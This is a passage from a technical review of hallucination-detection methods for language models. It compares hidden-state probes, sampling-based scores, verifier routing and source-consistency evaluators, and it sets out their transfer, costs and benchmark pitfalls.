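*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests how both sets of results could be right. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four. A probe trained on a particular form of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those types, so in most pairs it ranked the false statement above the true one. But a probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them. A shared direction can therefore exist even if a probe trained on a single dataset misses it. The combined probe had seen examples from every domain it was tested on, though, so we can't infer from its success how it would do on an unfamiliar one.

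The same work found that probes transferred better between sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and the five types of truth in base models than in the chat models trained from them. Updating a model could therefore change which tasks a single probe can cover.

### Which internal signals transfer

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 probe inputs while holding the rest of the procedure constant. They used seven datasets, grouped into short questions, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. The table gives average AUROCs for five of the inputs. The first column covers five models, while the transfer columns cover only Qwen3-8B, so small differences between columns mean little.

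| What the probe reads | Same dataset | New dataset, same task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last token's hidden state at the last layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The lookback ratio measures how much attention each part of the model pays to the prompt compared with the text it has already written. Internal variance consists of three numbers: two measures of how widely the hidden states spread across layers, and the average entropy of the token probabilities. It performed worse than the full hidden states on the original tasks, but its performance barely dropped on new ones. A probe with three inputs is far less able to learn the peculiarities of a dataset than one with thousands.

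However, the usefulness of internal variance can depend on the model and the training data. When Srey and colleagues repeated the transfer test on Gemma-3-12B, the ranking of the inputs changed substantially and no input dominated. They also found that the same measure of spread could indicate correct answers after training on one dataset and wrong answers after training on another.

### How prompts and labels change a probe

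The prompt affects the hidden states that a probe learns from. Srey and colleagues asked models to answer directly, after one sentence of reasoning, or after a longer chain. On two multiple-choice sets, reasoning lowered the AUROC of most probes, although the models' accuracy hardly changed. Averaging over a long chain of reasoning may dilute the signal from the answer, but tests that removed irrelevant sentences or averaged over selected tokens gave mixed results, so dilution is at most part of the explanation. On a set of mathematics problems, reasoning could improve both the answers and the probes. A team that changes its prompt should therefore retest its probe, even if the questions stay the same.

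Labels determine what a probe learns to predict. Srey and colleagues had a person check 100 answers from each of three datasets and compared the verdicts with automatic labels. On SciQ, a set of science questions, labels based on word overlap with the reference answer matched the person's verdicts only 56% of the time, while labels from a language model judge matched them 94% of the time. A probe trained on the word-overlap labels would partly learn to predict wording instead of correctness.

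Probes trained on the judge's labels also scored better, but this is weaker evidence because the same judge labelled the test answers. A judge that works well for one task may not suit another. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did well on short answers but marked every claim as true in a checked sample of text about books. Srey and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to label the longer texts instead.

### From benchmarks to open-ended text

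Benchmarks provide plenty of labelled answers, so a probe trained on them would be very convenient if it also worked on ordinary long text. Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 answers from their seven datasets. They then tested them on individual claims in texts about people, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. The table gives average AUROCs over these eight subjects:

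| Detector | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe trained on 256 claims from biographies | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on benchmarks | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Best of six detectors trained on benchmarks | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Average token entropy, no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, no training | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

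Srey and colleagues conclude that benchmark-trained probes are a useful starting point when the target data has no labels. Their results support this for some probes, but average token entropy did as well without training and needs only one answer from the model. The best trained detectors all used token probabilities. The ordinary hidden-state probe was among the best on its own benchmarks but only slightly better than guessing on the target data.

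A detector can do much worse on new texts even when the request changes only slightly. The biography probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.78 on texts that answered "Tell me a paragraph bio" of a person, but 0.65 on texts that answered "Tell me a bio". The wording may not have caused the drop, because the judge had reference evidence only for the first set, and the share of claims it marked correct rose from 33% in the first set to 67% in the second. Token entropy's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.69, so the second set wasn't harder for every detector. With Llama, however, the AUROCs of the probe and token entropy both fell by about 0.10.

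### Why benchmark scores can't be ranked together

The biography example combines a change in the data with a change in the labels. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that comparisons between benchmarks regularly do the same. They treat a published score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together:

score(d, B) = average over the items in B of μ(convert(output of d), label)

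where d is the detector, B is the benchmark and μ measures agreement. The conversion turns the detector's output into the form that the benchmark requires, for example by applying a threshold or combining scores for individual claims into one for the answer. Two scores are comparable only if the items, labels, conversion and measure of agreement are sufficiently alike.

How a dataset's errors arose determines which patterns a detector can exploit. The document-based answers in RAGTruth contain errors that models made while doing the intended task. The errors in PsiloQA were induced by withholding context the model needed to answer. HaluEval contains hallucinations that researchers deliberately had a model produce. Wilson and Akrout's results on HaluEval suggest that such synthetic errors may share a style that real ones lack. Induced errors come from a real model but overrepresent the kind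 of failure that the researchers provoked.

The task also depends on whether a benchmark labels whole answers, individual claims or spans of text. If one of an answer's ten claims is false, the first type labels the whole answer a hallucination, the second labels one claim false and nine correct, and the third marks the exact words that are wrong. A detector could be good at recognising that an answer contains an error and still be poor at locating it.

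Belikova and Rykov show how much span scores depend on the choice of measure. They took 154 model outputs in which several people had marked the errors, treated one person's marks as a detector's prediction and compared them with everyone else's. A measure that requires identical boundaries gave 0.29 when the reference was the text that most of the others had marked, but 0.07 when it was everything that any of them had marked. With the same change of reference, a measure that accepts any prediction inside a marked span rose from 0.41 to 0.75. A detector can get a perfect score on this second measure by marking a single character in each span.

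Detectors tested on different benchmarks therefore can't be ranked together. Comparing detectors requires testing them on the same answers and labels, and judging whether a detector transfers requires testing it on several benchmarks that differ in known ways.

### A shortcut in vision-language models

A detector can do well on several datasets because the same shortcut works on all of them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found an example in models that describe images, where the error was mentioning an object that isn't in the picture. They compared two scores based on token probabilities, which they call "black box", with five that use attention or hidden states. None of the seven required a trained classifier.

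Across 5,000 images and six open models, the two output scores had average AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72, while the five internal scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.81. But using only an object's position in the caption gave 0.80. Models tend to mention large, obvious objects first and make more mistakes on the small ones that follow.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the detectors relied on an object's position in the text by deleting the sentences before it and recording how its scores changed. They also replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which kept the object's position roughly the same. By comparing the two changes in LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attributed 93% and 98% of the drop in the two attention-based scores to position, and 20% and 67% of the drop in two scores based on similarity between hidden states. The fifth internal score uses only the image's hidden states and didn't depend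 on position.

The researchers then kept the captions but replaced each image with a blank grey one. A detector that checks the caption against the image should do no better than chance in this test. The two output scores fell to chance or below, but the attention-based scores hardly changed. Finally, they asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first. This moved errors towards the start of the caption, and the attention-based scores fell to near chance.

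The internal scores usually beat the output scores because they were much better at detecting wrongly named objects that the model would still name with a blank image, which suggests that the surrounding text had prompted the mistake. On errors that depended on the image, the output scores were about as good. Combining all the internal scores with position gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.66. Adding the two output scores raised it to 0.71, so they contained information that the other scores lacked.

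This doesn't show that trained probes for text use the same shortcut, since the affected scores mostly measure attention in image captioning. But Chakrabarti found that errors in long text can also become more common as an answer continues, so tests of probes on long answers should include position in the answer as a baseline.

### Reading another model's text

Replacing the generator normally means refitting the probe, and outsiders can't probe a closed generator. One solution is to run the finished text through a second, open model, called a stand-in, and apply the detector to the stand-in's hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues trained such probes on 15,090 RAGTruth answers from six generators. The stand-in processed the documents, the question and the answer together. With each of the four stand-ins they tried, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to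 0.89 on test answers from the same six generators. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02.

The generators' error rates ranged from about 9% to over 50%, so part of the overall AUROC may come from recognising text by a weak generator. With a threshold of 0.5, the best probe had an F1 of 0.76 overall but only 0.40 on the two generators with error rates near 10%. The threshold therefore has to be reset when the generator changes, even if the probe keeps working.

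Probes on hidden states also did much better than asking the stand-ins directly whether the documents supported the answer, which produced AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled answers and asking directly used none.

Results are weaker without source documents. Srey and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as a stand-in to read claims written by Qwen3-8B. An average of three probes reached an AUROC of 0.69 with the stand-in's signals, compared with 0.67 with Qwen3-8B's own. With Gemma-3-12B as the stand-in, the AUROC was 0.62. A smaller model from the same family can be sufficient, and a larger stand-in isn't necessarily better.

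Belikova and Rykov point out that a stand-in model replaces the generator's signal with a different one, and argue that researchers should report this explicitly. The stand-in has no record of the generator's uncertainty, but if it has learned the right answer, it may help catch a mistake the generator makes with confidence. Good results from a stand-in don't establish that the generator's own hidden states contained signs of the mistake.

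### Readable scores shift too

Readable scores have no weights to refit, but their values still depend on the data and settings. On the open-ended texts from Qwen3-8B, average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 for films but only 0.57 for events. A fixed threshold also has to work across different error rates. The share of correct claims ranged from 33% to 95% across the models and subjects that Srey and colleagues tested.

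Scores based on repeated answers also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. If a one-token answer i has probability pᵢ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose there are two, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and different meanings. Their semantic entropy is 0.72 bits at a temperature of 1. It falls to 0.32 bits at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 0.92 bits at a temperature of 2, although the model and the question are the same. A threshold chosen at one temperature therefore can't be carried over to another.

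The entailment model inside a readable score is a trained model, and its accuracy can vary between tasks. Rathmayr and colleagues tested MiniCheck, a model that judges whether a source supports a text, on the RAGTruth answers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.61 across the three types of task. Srey and colleagues tested AlignScore with the same threshold of 0.5 on each dataset, and its verdicts matched a person's on 95% of PopQA answers, 87% of TriviaQA answers and 60% of SciQ answers. Both tests compared an answer with a reference or source rather than with another sampled answer, but semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT rely on similar judgements from their entailment models.

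Readable scores can rank answers from new data or a new model before anyone has labelled examples, which gives them one clear advantage over internal detectors. Setting a reliable threshold still requires labels, though. Srey and colleagues found that most of their probes stopped improving much after 128 to 256 labelled answers from the target dataset. If a team using an open-weight model labels a few hundred answers to set a threshold, it could use the same answers to refit a probe, provided it keeps some aside for testing.

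## What detection costs and how the two kinds are combined

A team pays for a few hundred labelled answers once per task or model, but it pays for five extra samples every time a user asks a question. Comparing the two kinds of detector therefore means separating recurring costs from those that come before deployment:

| Cost | Repeated sampling | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Extra generation | Several further answers to every question | None after training |
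| Extra model calls | Entailment checks on pairs of answers | None, unless the model has to reread the text |
| Added delay | Time to write and compare the samples, though software can write them in parallel | Almost none |
| Labelled data | To set a threshold | To train the probe and set a threshold |
| Engineering | Ordinary requests to a model | Changes to the software that runs the model |
| Access to weights | Not needed | Needed |

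Perplexity and similar scores avoid most of these costs because they need no extra answers.

### The cost of checking one answer

*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses the common rule of thumb that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token, or 4.8 trillion for a 300-token answer.

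Five further samples add 1,500 generated tokens, or 24 trillion operations. Grouping the five by meaning then takes up to 20 calls to an entailment model, because there are ten pairs and the test runs in both directions. The number falls if the software skips the second direction whenever the first one fails. An entailment model with 1 billion parameters would need 1.2 trillion operations to read two 300-token answers, so 20 calls could take as much computation as generating the samples. They would take much less time, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one. The entailment model that Xue and colleagues used accepts at most 512 tokens, so it couldn't read two answers of this length in full.

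A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000 operations per token, roughly half multiplications and half additions. This is about one two-millionth of the work of generating the token. Scoring all 300 tokens takes about 2.5 million operations, or about one ten-millionth of the work of writing the five samples.

This comparison leaves out the work of building the probe. A team that trains it on 2,000 answers of the same length first has to generate 600,000 tokens, as many as sampling would add for 400 answers. If a reviewer needs three minutes per answer, labelling all 2,000 takes 100 hours. Another language model can label them faster, but the probe may then learn that model's mistakes. The team has to repeat much of this work when it changes the model the probe was built for.

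The comparison also assumes that the software kept the hidden states. If it discarded them, the model has to process the text again. This takes another 4.8 trillion operations for the answer alone, a fifth of what the five samples require. Keeping the states from one layer avoids the second pass and uses about 2.5 megabytes per answer, at two bytes per number.

### Measured running times

Li and colleagues timed the detectors in OpenHalDet on up to 100 examples, using Llama-3.2-3B on a single graphics processor. They averaged the times over four datasets, which cover science questions, questions about a passage, mathematics and programming.

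| Detector | Seconds per 100 examples | Extra generated tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 10.9 | 3 |
| MIND | 84.3 | 0 |
| Self-evaluation | 173.9 | 68 |
| Lexical similarity | 435.3 | 224 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 441.1 | 224 |
| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 224 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 452.9 | 224 |

The sampling scores took almost 100 times as long as perplexity or SAPLMA, and nearly all of that time went to generating the samples. Lexical similarity, which only compares wording, took 435 seconds, and semantic entropy, which also checks entailment, took 9 seconds more. However, the sampled answers averaged only 45 tokens, so entailment checks would probably take a larger share of the time with longer text.

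Some of these totals don't show how long a method takes in use. The semantic entropy probe needs samples only for its training examples, and once trained it scores an answer in less than a millisecond. Preparation took all but half a second of MIND's 84 seconds. The benchmark lists 5.1 seconds for SAR, a score that combines sampled answers with their probabilities. SAR uses the same five samples as the methods that took over 430 seconds, so its figure apparently omits the time needed to generate them.

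The timing tests also suggest that SAPLMA can perform poorly when it has few labelled examples. Its average AUROC was 0.58 in these tests, compared with 0.77 for perplexity. In the full benchmark, SAPLMA scored between 0.73 and 0.76 with the same model on question answering, mathematics and programming. It probably did worse in the timing tests because they used only 100 examples per dataset, which left about 60 for training. Only about 20 were left for testing, so the exact figures are unreliable.

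### Where repeated sampling earns its price

Li and colleagues conclude that extra samples add little on question answering but are more competitive on reasoning and programming. The full benchmark's AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B show the pattern:

| Task | Perplexity | Best output score from samples | Best trained white-box detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
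| Summarisation | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Programming | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A team without access to hidden states could consider sampling for the last four tasks. On question answering and retrieved documents, sampling doesn't beat perplexity, even though the table reports the best of six sampling scores, chosen after the fact. Mathematics and programming answers contain many tokens whose probabilities have little to do with whether the result is right, which may be why perplexity does badly there.

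A team that has a good probe has much less reason to sample. On this model, sampling had a clear lead over the trained detectors only in summarisation and multilingual reading, where the best scores were 0.80 and 0.75. Another option is self-evaluation, which prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true. It scored 0.76 on mathematics and 0.77 on programming with one extra call instead of five. The programming result rests partly on a test set of only 33 answers, but a single call takes little enough compute to try first.

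### Calling a second model for doubtful cases

Running extra checks on every answer is wasteful if most answers are clearly safe or clearly doubtful. *Verify when Uncertain* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) tests a design that calls a second model only for the answers in between.

Xue and colleagues first examined how much scores based on repeated answers could improve. They sampled ten answers per question and had an entailment model compare every pair, which produced a ten-by-ten table. Semantic entropy and several related scores are formulas applied to such a table. They then trained a neural network on labelled tables to find the best formula it could. The best existing score performed nearly as well as the trained network in every combination of three open models and two question sets.

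This suggests that new formulas for the same table are unlikely to help much. It doesn't establish a limit for all black-box detectors, because the network received only the entailment numbers, not the question or the wording of the answers. The best existing score varied between settings, so a team would need labelled data to identify it.

A second model adds information that the table lacks. *SAC3* (2023) had already compared a model's answers with those of another model, using rephrased versions of the question as well. Xue and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to use the second model, which they call the verifier. Their method computes two scores:

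s_self = 1 − average entailment between the model's own answers

s_cross = 1 − average entailment between the model's answers and the verifier's

It then works as follows:

1. If s_self is below a lower threshold, accept the answer.
2. If s_self is above an upper threshold, flag the answer.
3. Otherwise, sample ten answers from the verifier and flag the original answer if s_cross is too high.

One example shows what the verifier can add. When asked who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)", Llama-3-70B named Elkie Brooks in nine of ten samples and Chris Rea, the right answer, in one. Of the 100 entries in the table, 18 compare answers that name different singers, so s_self is only about 0.18. The verifier, Mixtral-8x7B, was the weaker model overall, but it named Chris Rea all ten times, and s_cross was 0.92.

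The example also shows a weakness of the two-stage design. With a lower threshold of 0.2, the method would accept "Elkie Brooks" without consulting Mixtral. A mistake that the model repeats with confidence looks safe in the first stage, even though a second model is most useful for catching that kind of mistake. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these mistakes but also send more correct answers to the verifier.

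This may be why the savings are modest. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, the second model raised AUROC by up to about 0.10 on two question sets and 0.07 on a third. The table gives the share of questions that had to go to the verifier to keep part of that gain:

| Question set | Calls needed for 70% of the gain | Calls needed for 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 43.0% | 78.5% |
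| Natural Questions | 39.5% | 72.0% |

Compared with calling the verifier every time, keeping 95% of the gain saves 13.5% to 28% of the verifier's cost and lowers AUROC by about 0.005. Keeping 70% of the gain saves more than half of that cost but lowers AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03.

These percentages exclude the first stage, which always needs ten samples from the original model. If the two models are the same size, the whole procedure uses only about 7% to 14% less compute. A large verifier can also account for most of the compute. Calling a 70-billion-parameter verifier for 72% of questions adds about seven times the compute needed to sample ten answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. Xue and colleagues found that Mixtral performed especially well when compute was limited, because it uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token.

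When the verifier was weaker than the original model, accuracy rose with more calls up to a point and then fell, so a team needs labelled answers to choose the thresholds. Xue and colleagues used 400 questions, and their thresholds worked nearly as well on other questions from the same dataset. All their tests used question-answering datasets and older open models, so the best division of work may differ for long answers or current systems.

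### A probe that decides what to verify

The two-stage method has to generate ten samples before it can determine whether a question needs more attention. DRIFT, the probe that Bhatnagar and colleagues described in January 2026, needs only the question. It uses the question's hidden states to estimate the chance of a correct answer while the model starts writing. If the chance is high, the user gets the answer with no extra delay. If it is low, the system sends the question to a slower process, such as a stronger model, a document search or a check against another model.

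By the rule of thumb above, the claimed overhead of less than 0.1% of one token's computation is plausible for the smallest version of the probe, which reads one vector. The main version is a small transformer that processes every token of the question. With 4 million parameters and a 20-token question, it would need about 160 million operations, about 1% of the computation a 7-billion-parameter model uses for one token. Either amount is trivial compared with the computation for a full answer.

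Deciding before the model answers lowers accuracy somewhat. For Qwen2.5-7B, the question-only probe had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.87 on four question sets, while a probe that also read the answer scored between 0.87 and 0.94. Even the question-only probe beat semantic entropy on all four sets, but it relied on GPT-4o to grade about 73,000 answers for each model across the sets, whereas semantic entropy used no labels.

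Bhatnagar and colleagues also tested having the system decline the questions that the probe scored as riskiest. On TriviaQA, they report that accuracy rose from 85.7% on all questions to 91.6% after removing the riskiest 20%, and to 95.6% after removing 40%. The 85.7% figure is uncertain, because their table of labels lists the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA as only 56.7%.

If the reported curve is right, the model makes 143 errors on 1,000 questions, and about 76 of them are in the riskiest 200. The router would send away those 200 questions, including about 124 that the model would have answered correctly. The other 67 or so errors, just under half of the total, would reach users without a further check. According to Bhatnagar and colleagues, the probe can't detect errors caused by false training data or faulty reasoning.

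They don't report the cost or accuracy of the complete router, so its savings are hypothetical. If a stronger model costs ten times as much per question, sending it 20% of questions brings the average cost to 3 units, compared with 10 for using it every time. The loss in accuracy would depend on how the stronger model performs on the difficult questions and how often it would have corrected the errors that the probe missed.

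A probe could also select which answers to check by sampling. In the earlier 300-token example, sampling only the riskiest fifth would add an average of 300 generated tokens per answer instead of 1,500. Most answers would need only the probe, which takes little compute, and reviewers of the doubtful ones could see the conflicting samples instead of having to interpret the probe's score. But sampling can't catch errors that the probe misses. If the probe flags 53% of errors and the sampling score catches 80% of those, the system catches only about 42% overall.

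### A small stand-in for a closed model

The detectors in the previous section that run another model's text through an open stand-in relied on labelled answers. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, ACL 2026) introduces DisAAD, which instead trains a small stand-in to imitate a closed model and needs no labels for right and wrong answers.

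The training set contains 1,000 answers from the closed model, ten for each of 100 prompts. The ten are chosen from 15 sampled answers: the one generated at the lowest temperature and the nine most similar to it. The stand-in, usually a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, learns to reproduce these answers. A second small network learns to distinguish the imitations from the originals, and the stand-in also learns to produce imitations that this network misclassifies as originals.

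To score a new answer, the stand-in reads the question and the closed model's text. DisAAD then looks at the stand-in's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. It treats the size of the logits as the amount of evidence and measures the lack of evidence at each token:

u = K / [(α₁ + 1) + … + (α_K + 1)]

where α₁ to α_K are the K highest logits, with negative values set to zero. If ten candidates all have logits of 20, u is about 0.05. If they all have logits of 2, it is 0.33, although the ten candidates are equally likely in both cases. DisAAD multiplies u by a measure of how evenly the evidence is spread across the candidates and averages the result over the least reliable fifth of the tokens.

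It is debatable whether the size of a logit measures evidence, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and standard training depends only on the probabilities. In the experiments, DisAAD's score had a higher average AUROC than the entropy of the same stand-in's probabilities, but only by 0.01 to 0.05 across three target models.

With GPT-4 as the target, DisAAD's AUROC was 0.81 on TruthfulQA, 0.70 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on TriviaQA. Its average was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the best sampling method, a relative improvement that Cui and colleagues report as 18.2%.

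Imitation seems to explain little of that lead. On TruthfulQA, an untrained stand-in already reached 0.78 with GPT-4's answers, and training added only 0.03. The gains for the other two targets were similar. The score may therefore depend mostly on the small model's estimate of how plausible the answer is, and only a little on GPT-4's own uncertainty. Half of the training prompts came from the evaluation dataset, so training could help less on unfamiliar questions.

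DisAAD needs only 1,500 answers for training, as many as a five-sample detector would request for 300 questions. After that, each check takes one pass through the small model. For a 300-token answer, that is about 1.8 trillion operations, compared with 24 trillion for five samples from a model with 8 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues give no running times.

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* describes another way to move sampling into training. A small student model learns from sampled answers to predict, before the main model writes anything, how widely the possible answers to a question will vary in meaning. On TriviaQA and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the student's predictions were competitive with measuring that variation by sampling.

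The untrained stand-in performed almost as well as the trained one, so a customer of a closed model could start with an ordinary small model and a few hundred graded answers. The customer could use those answers to test whether the small model beats the token probabilities or the sampling score already available, and whether training it to imitate the closed model would be worth the extra work.

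## Scores that compare an answer with its source

When a language model answers from supplied documents, a detector can compare the answer with those documents instead of estimating the model's uncertainty. Like fact-checking, this can catch confident errors. However, the score measures only whether the answer is faithful to the documents, not whether the documents are true or whether the model used them.

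### From claims to a single score

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Software, often another language model, splits the answer into claims that a reader could check separately.
2. The detector pairs each claim with each supplied passage.
3. An entailment model reads each pair and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. For each claim, the detector keeps the highest probability of support from any passage.
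5. It combines these values into one score for the answer.

With the minimum as the last step, the score is

support = min over claims j of [max over passages d of P(d entails claim j)]

Suppose a model describes a bridge in four claims, using two passages. The entailment model gives these probabilities of support:

| Claim | Passage A | Passage B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1912 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
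| The bridge has a steel arch | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The bridge carries two tram lines | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| The bridge closed for repairs in 1971 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The mean of the last column is 0.73 and the minimum is 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector that uses the mean accepts the answer and one that uses the minimum flags it. The harmonic mean, which divides the number of values by the sum of their reciprocals, is 0.26 because the reciprocal of 0.08 makes up most of that sum.

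As an answer gets longer, the mean support score becomes less sensitive to a single unsupported claim, while the minimum produces more false alarms. If 19 claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the mean is still 0.905, but the minimum is 0.05. If the entailment model wrongly gives low scores to 5% of well-supported claims, independently of each other, the minimum has a 19% chance of falsely flagging a fully supported answer with four claims and a 64% chance with 20 claims.

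A single number also doesn't show which claim is weak. An answer with four claims that each score 0.73 has the same mean as the bridge answer, but a reviewer would handle the two answers differently. The full table shows that the weak claim is the repair date. Its support could be 0.08 because passage B dates the repairs to 1978 or because neither passage mentions repairs. Including each claim's probability of contradiction would help the reviewer tell these cases apart. The reviewer can correct a claim that passage B contradicts, but a claim that neither passage mentions may be true and needs another source.

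Keeping only the best passage can hide a conflict between sources. If passage A is out of date and passage B reports that the tram lines have gone, the third claim still scores 0.92. The same step can also cause false alarms, because a claim such as "The bridge opened six years after the tunnel" may need one date from each passage, and neither passage supports it alone. Giving the entailment model all the passages together would solve this, but many such models accept only short inputs.

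*Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) describes a score computed by finding the best match in the source for each sentence of the answer and averaging how closely they match. The method also flags the sentence with the weakest match as a possible hallucination, so a reviewer can check that sentence first. One version measures the match by the similarity of sentence vectors, and a second approach uses entailment.

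### Trained consistency models

A trained consistency model compares the complete answer with its source in one step. The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), from the company Vectara, reads both and returns a number between 0 and 1. Vectara trained it on correct and hallucinated answers from various language models. Sardana (2025) explains in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* that a score of 0.8 is meant to indicate an 80% probability that the answer is consistent with the source. If the source is "I am in the United States", HHEM gives 0.3 to the answer "I am in California", which could be true but doesn't follow from the source.

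A single score is convenient, but it doesn't show which claim or passage lowered it. Sardana found that HHEM worked better when it was given the question along with the source. An answer such as "1912" can be checked only when combined with its question.

Sardana compared HHEM version 2.1 with four other evaluators on six sets of answers based on documents. One, a general language model acting as a judge, rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Two others, Prometheus 2 and Lynx, are language models that their developers trained further on rated or annotated answers. The fourth was Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), which combines a model's review of its own answer with agreement between sampled answers and token probabilities. TLM and the judge both used GPT-4o mini.

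| Dataset | What the questions require | Best evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Combining figures from financial reports | TLM and the judge |
| ELI5 | Simple explanations of complicated ideas | Prometheus and TLM, neither very accurate |
| FinanceBench | Direct questions about company filings | TLM and the judge |
| PubmedQA | Answers from medical abstracts | Prometheus and TLM |
| CovidQA | Answers from Covid-19 research | TLM, then Prometheus and the judge |
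| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic | TLM, then the judge |

TLM was best or joint best on every dataset, and HHEM on none, but Cleanlab has a commercial interest in this result. Sardana is the sole author and lists San Jose State University as his affiliation, but Cleanlab hosts both the study's code and the version of FinQA that he prepared. He also cites an earlier benchmark that favoured TLM, whose author co-wrote Cleanlab's article introducing TLM. These ties don't make the results wrong, and others can check them using the public code, but an independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it to choose a product.

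The test also put HHEM at a disadvantage. Sardana counted any incorrect answer as a hallucination, whereas HHEM tests only consistency with the source. On FinQA and DROP, the right answer often comes from a calculation that no passage contains, so a consistency model may have nothing to match it with. The results for Lynx cover only two datasets because its developers had trained it on the other four.

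Sardana argues that trained evaluators may fall behind as newer models make different errors, while a judge or TLM can use any new language model. This is plausible, but an evaluator built on a new language model also needs retesting.

### Angles between question, source and answer

An embedding model offers a cheaper comparison. It converts a whole text into one vector, and texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. Marín (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, introduced a score based on the angles between three such vectors:

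SGI = θ(answer, question) / θ(answer, source)

where θ is the angle between two vectors. An answer at 60° from the question and 40° from the source has an SGI of 1.5. One at 40° from the question and 50° from the source has an SGI of 0.8. The idea is that an answer based on the source should move towards the source's content, while an answer that ignores it stays closer to the question.

The score works best when the question and the source are far apart. Angles obey the triangle inequality, so

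|θ(question, source) / θ(answer, source) − 1| ≤ SGI ≤ θ(question, source) / θ(answer, source) + 1

Suppose the answer lies 50° from the source. If the question is only 10° from the source, SGI must be between 0.8 and 1.2, whatever the answer contains. If the question is 60° from the source, SGI can range from 0.2 to 2.2.

In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Marín (2026) tested SGI on 10,000 question-answering examples from HaluEval with five embedding models. The average SGI was 1.18 for faithful answers and 0.91 for hallucinated ones. AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.82 and averaged 0.805.

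The Directional Grounding Index (DGI) needs no source document when it scores an answer. It uses the direction from the question's vector to the answer's:

d = (r − q) / |r − q|

DGI = d · m

where q and r are the vectors for the question and the answer, each scaled to length 1. The vector m is the average of d over question-answer pairs that someone has verified, also scaled to length 1. DGI runs from −1 to 1, and a low value means that the answer departs from its question in an unusual direction. CERT, an online demonstration, offers both indices and compares them with HHEM.

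DGI's results depend heavily on which benchmark the verified pairs come from. When the pairs came from the same benchmark as the test answers, DGI's AUROC was 0.99 on HaluEval's questions, 0.68 on its dialogues and 0.76 on TruthfulQA. When they came from one of the other two benchmarks, the average AUROC was 0.50. Marín thinks that DGI picks up the style of fabricated errors, as earlier results on HaluEval also suggested, and that this style varies between benchmarks.

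He then tested DGI on 142 question-answer items about finance, medicine and law. The false answers included redefined terms and invented institutions, such as a "Federal Department of Inflation Control" in place of the FDIC, the US deposit insurer. DGI reached an AUROC of 0.96, and Marín calls this kind of detection ready for production. But a person wrote the false answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the correct ones, so DGI could have been separating human writing from model writing instead of false answers from correct ones. He identifies the same kind of problem in the benchmarks. A fair test would need correct and false answers from the same writer.

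### Why a wrong answer can lie close to its source

Marín distinguishes three types of hallucination. An unfaithful answer ignores the source, a confabulation introduces invented content from outside the topic, and a factual error is a wrong detail in an otherwise suitable answer. He expects SGI to detect the first type and DGI the second, but expects both to miss the third when no source is available.

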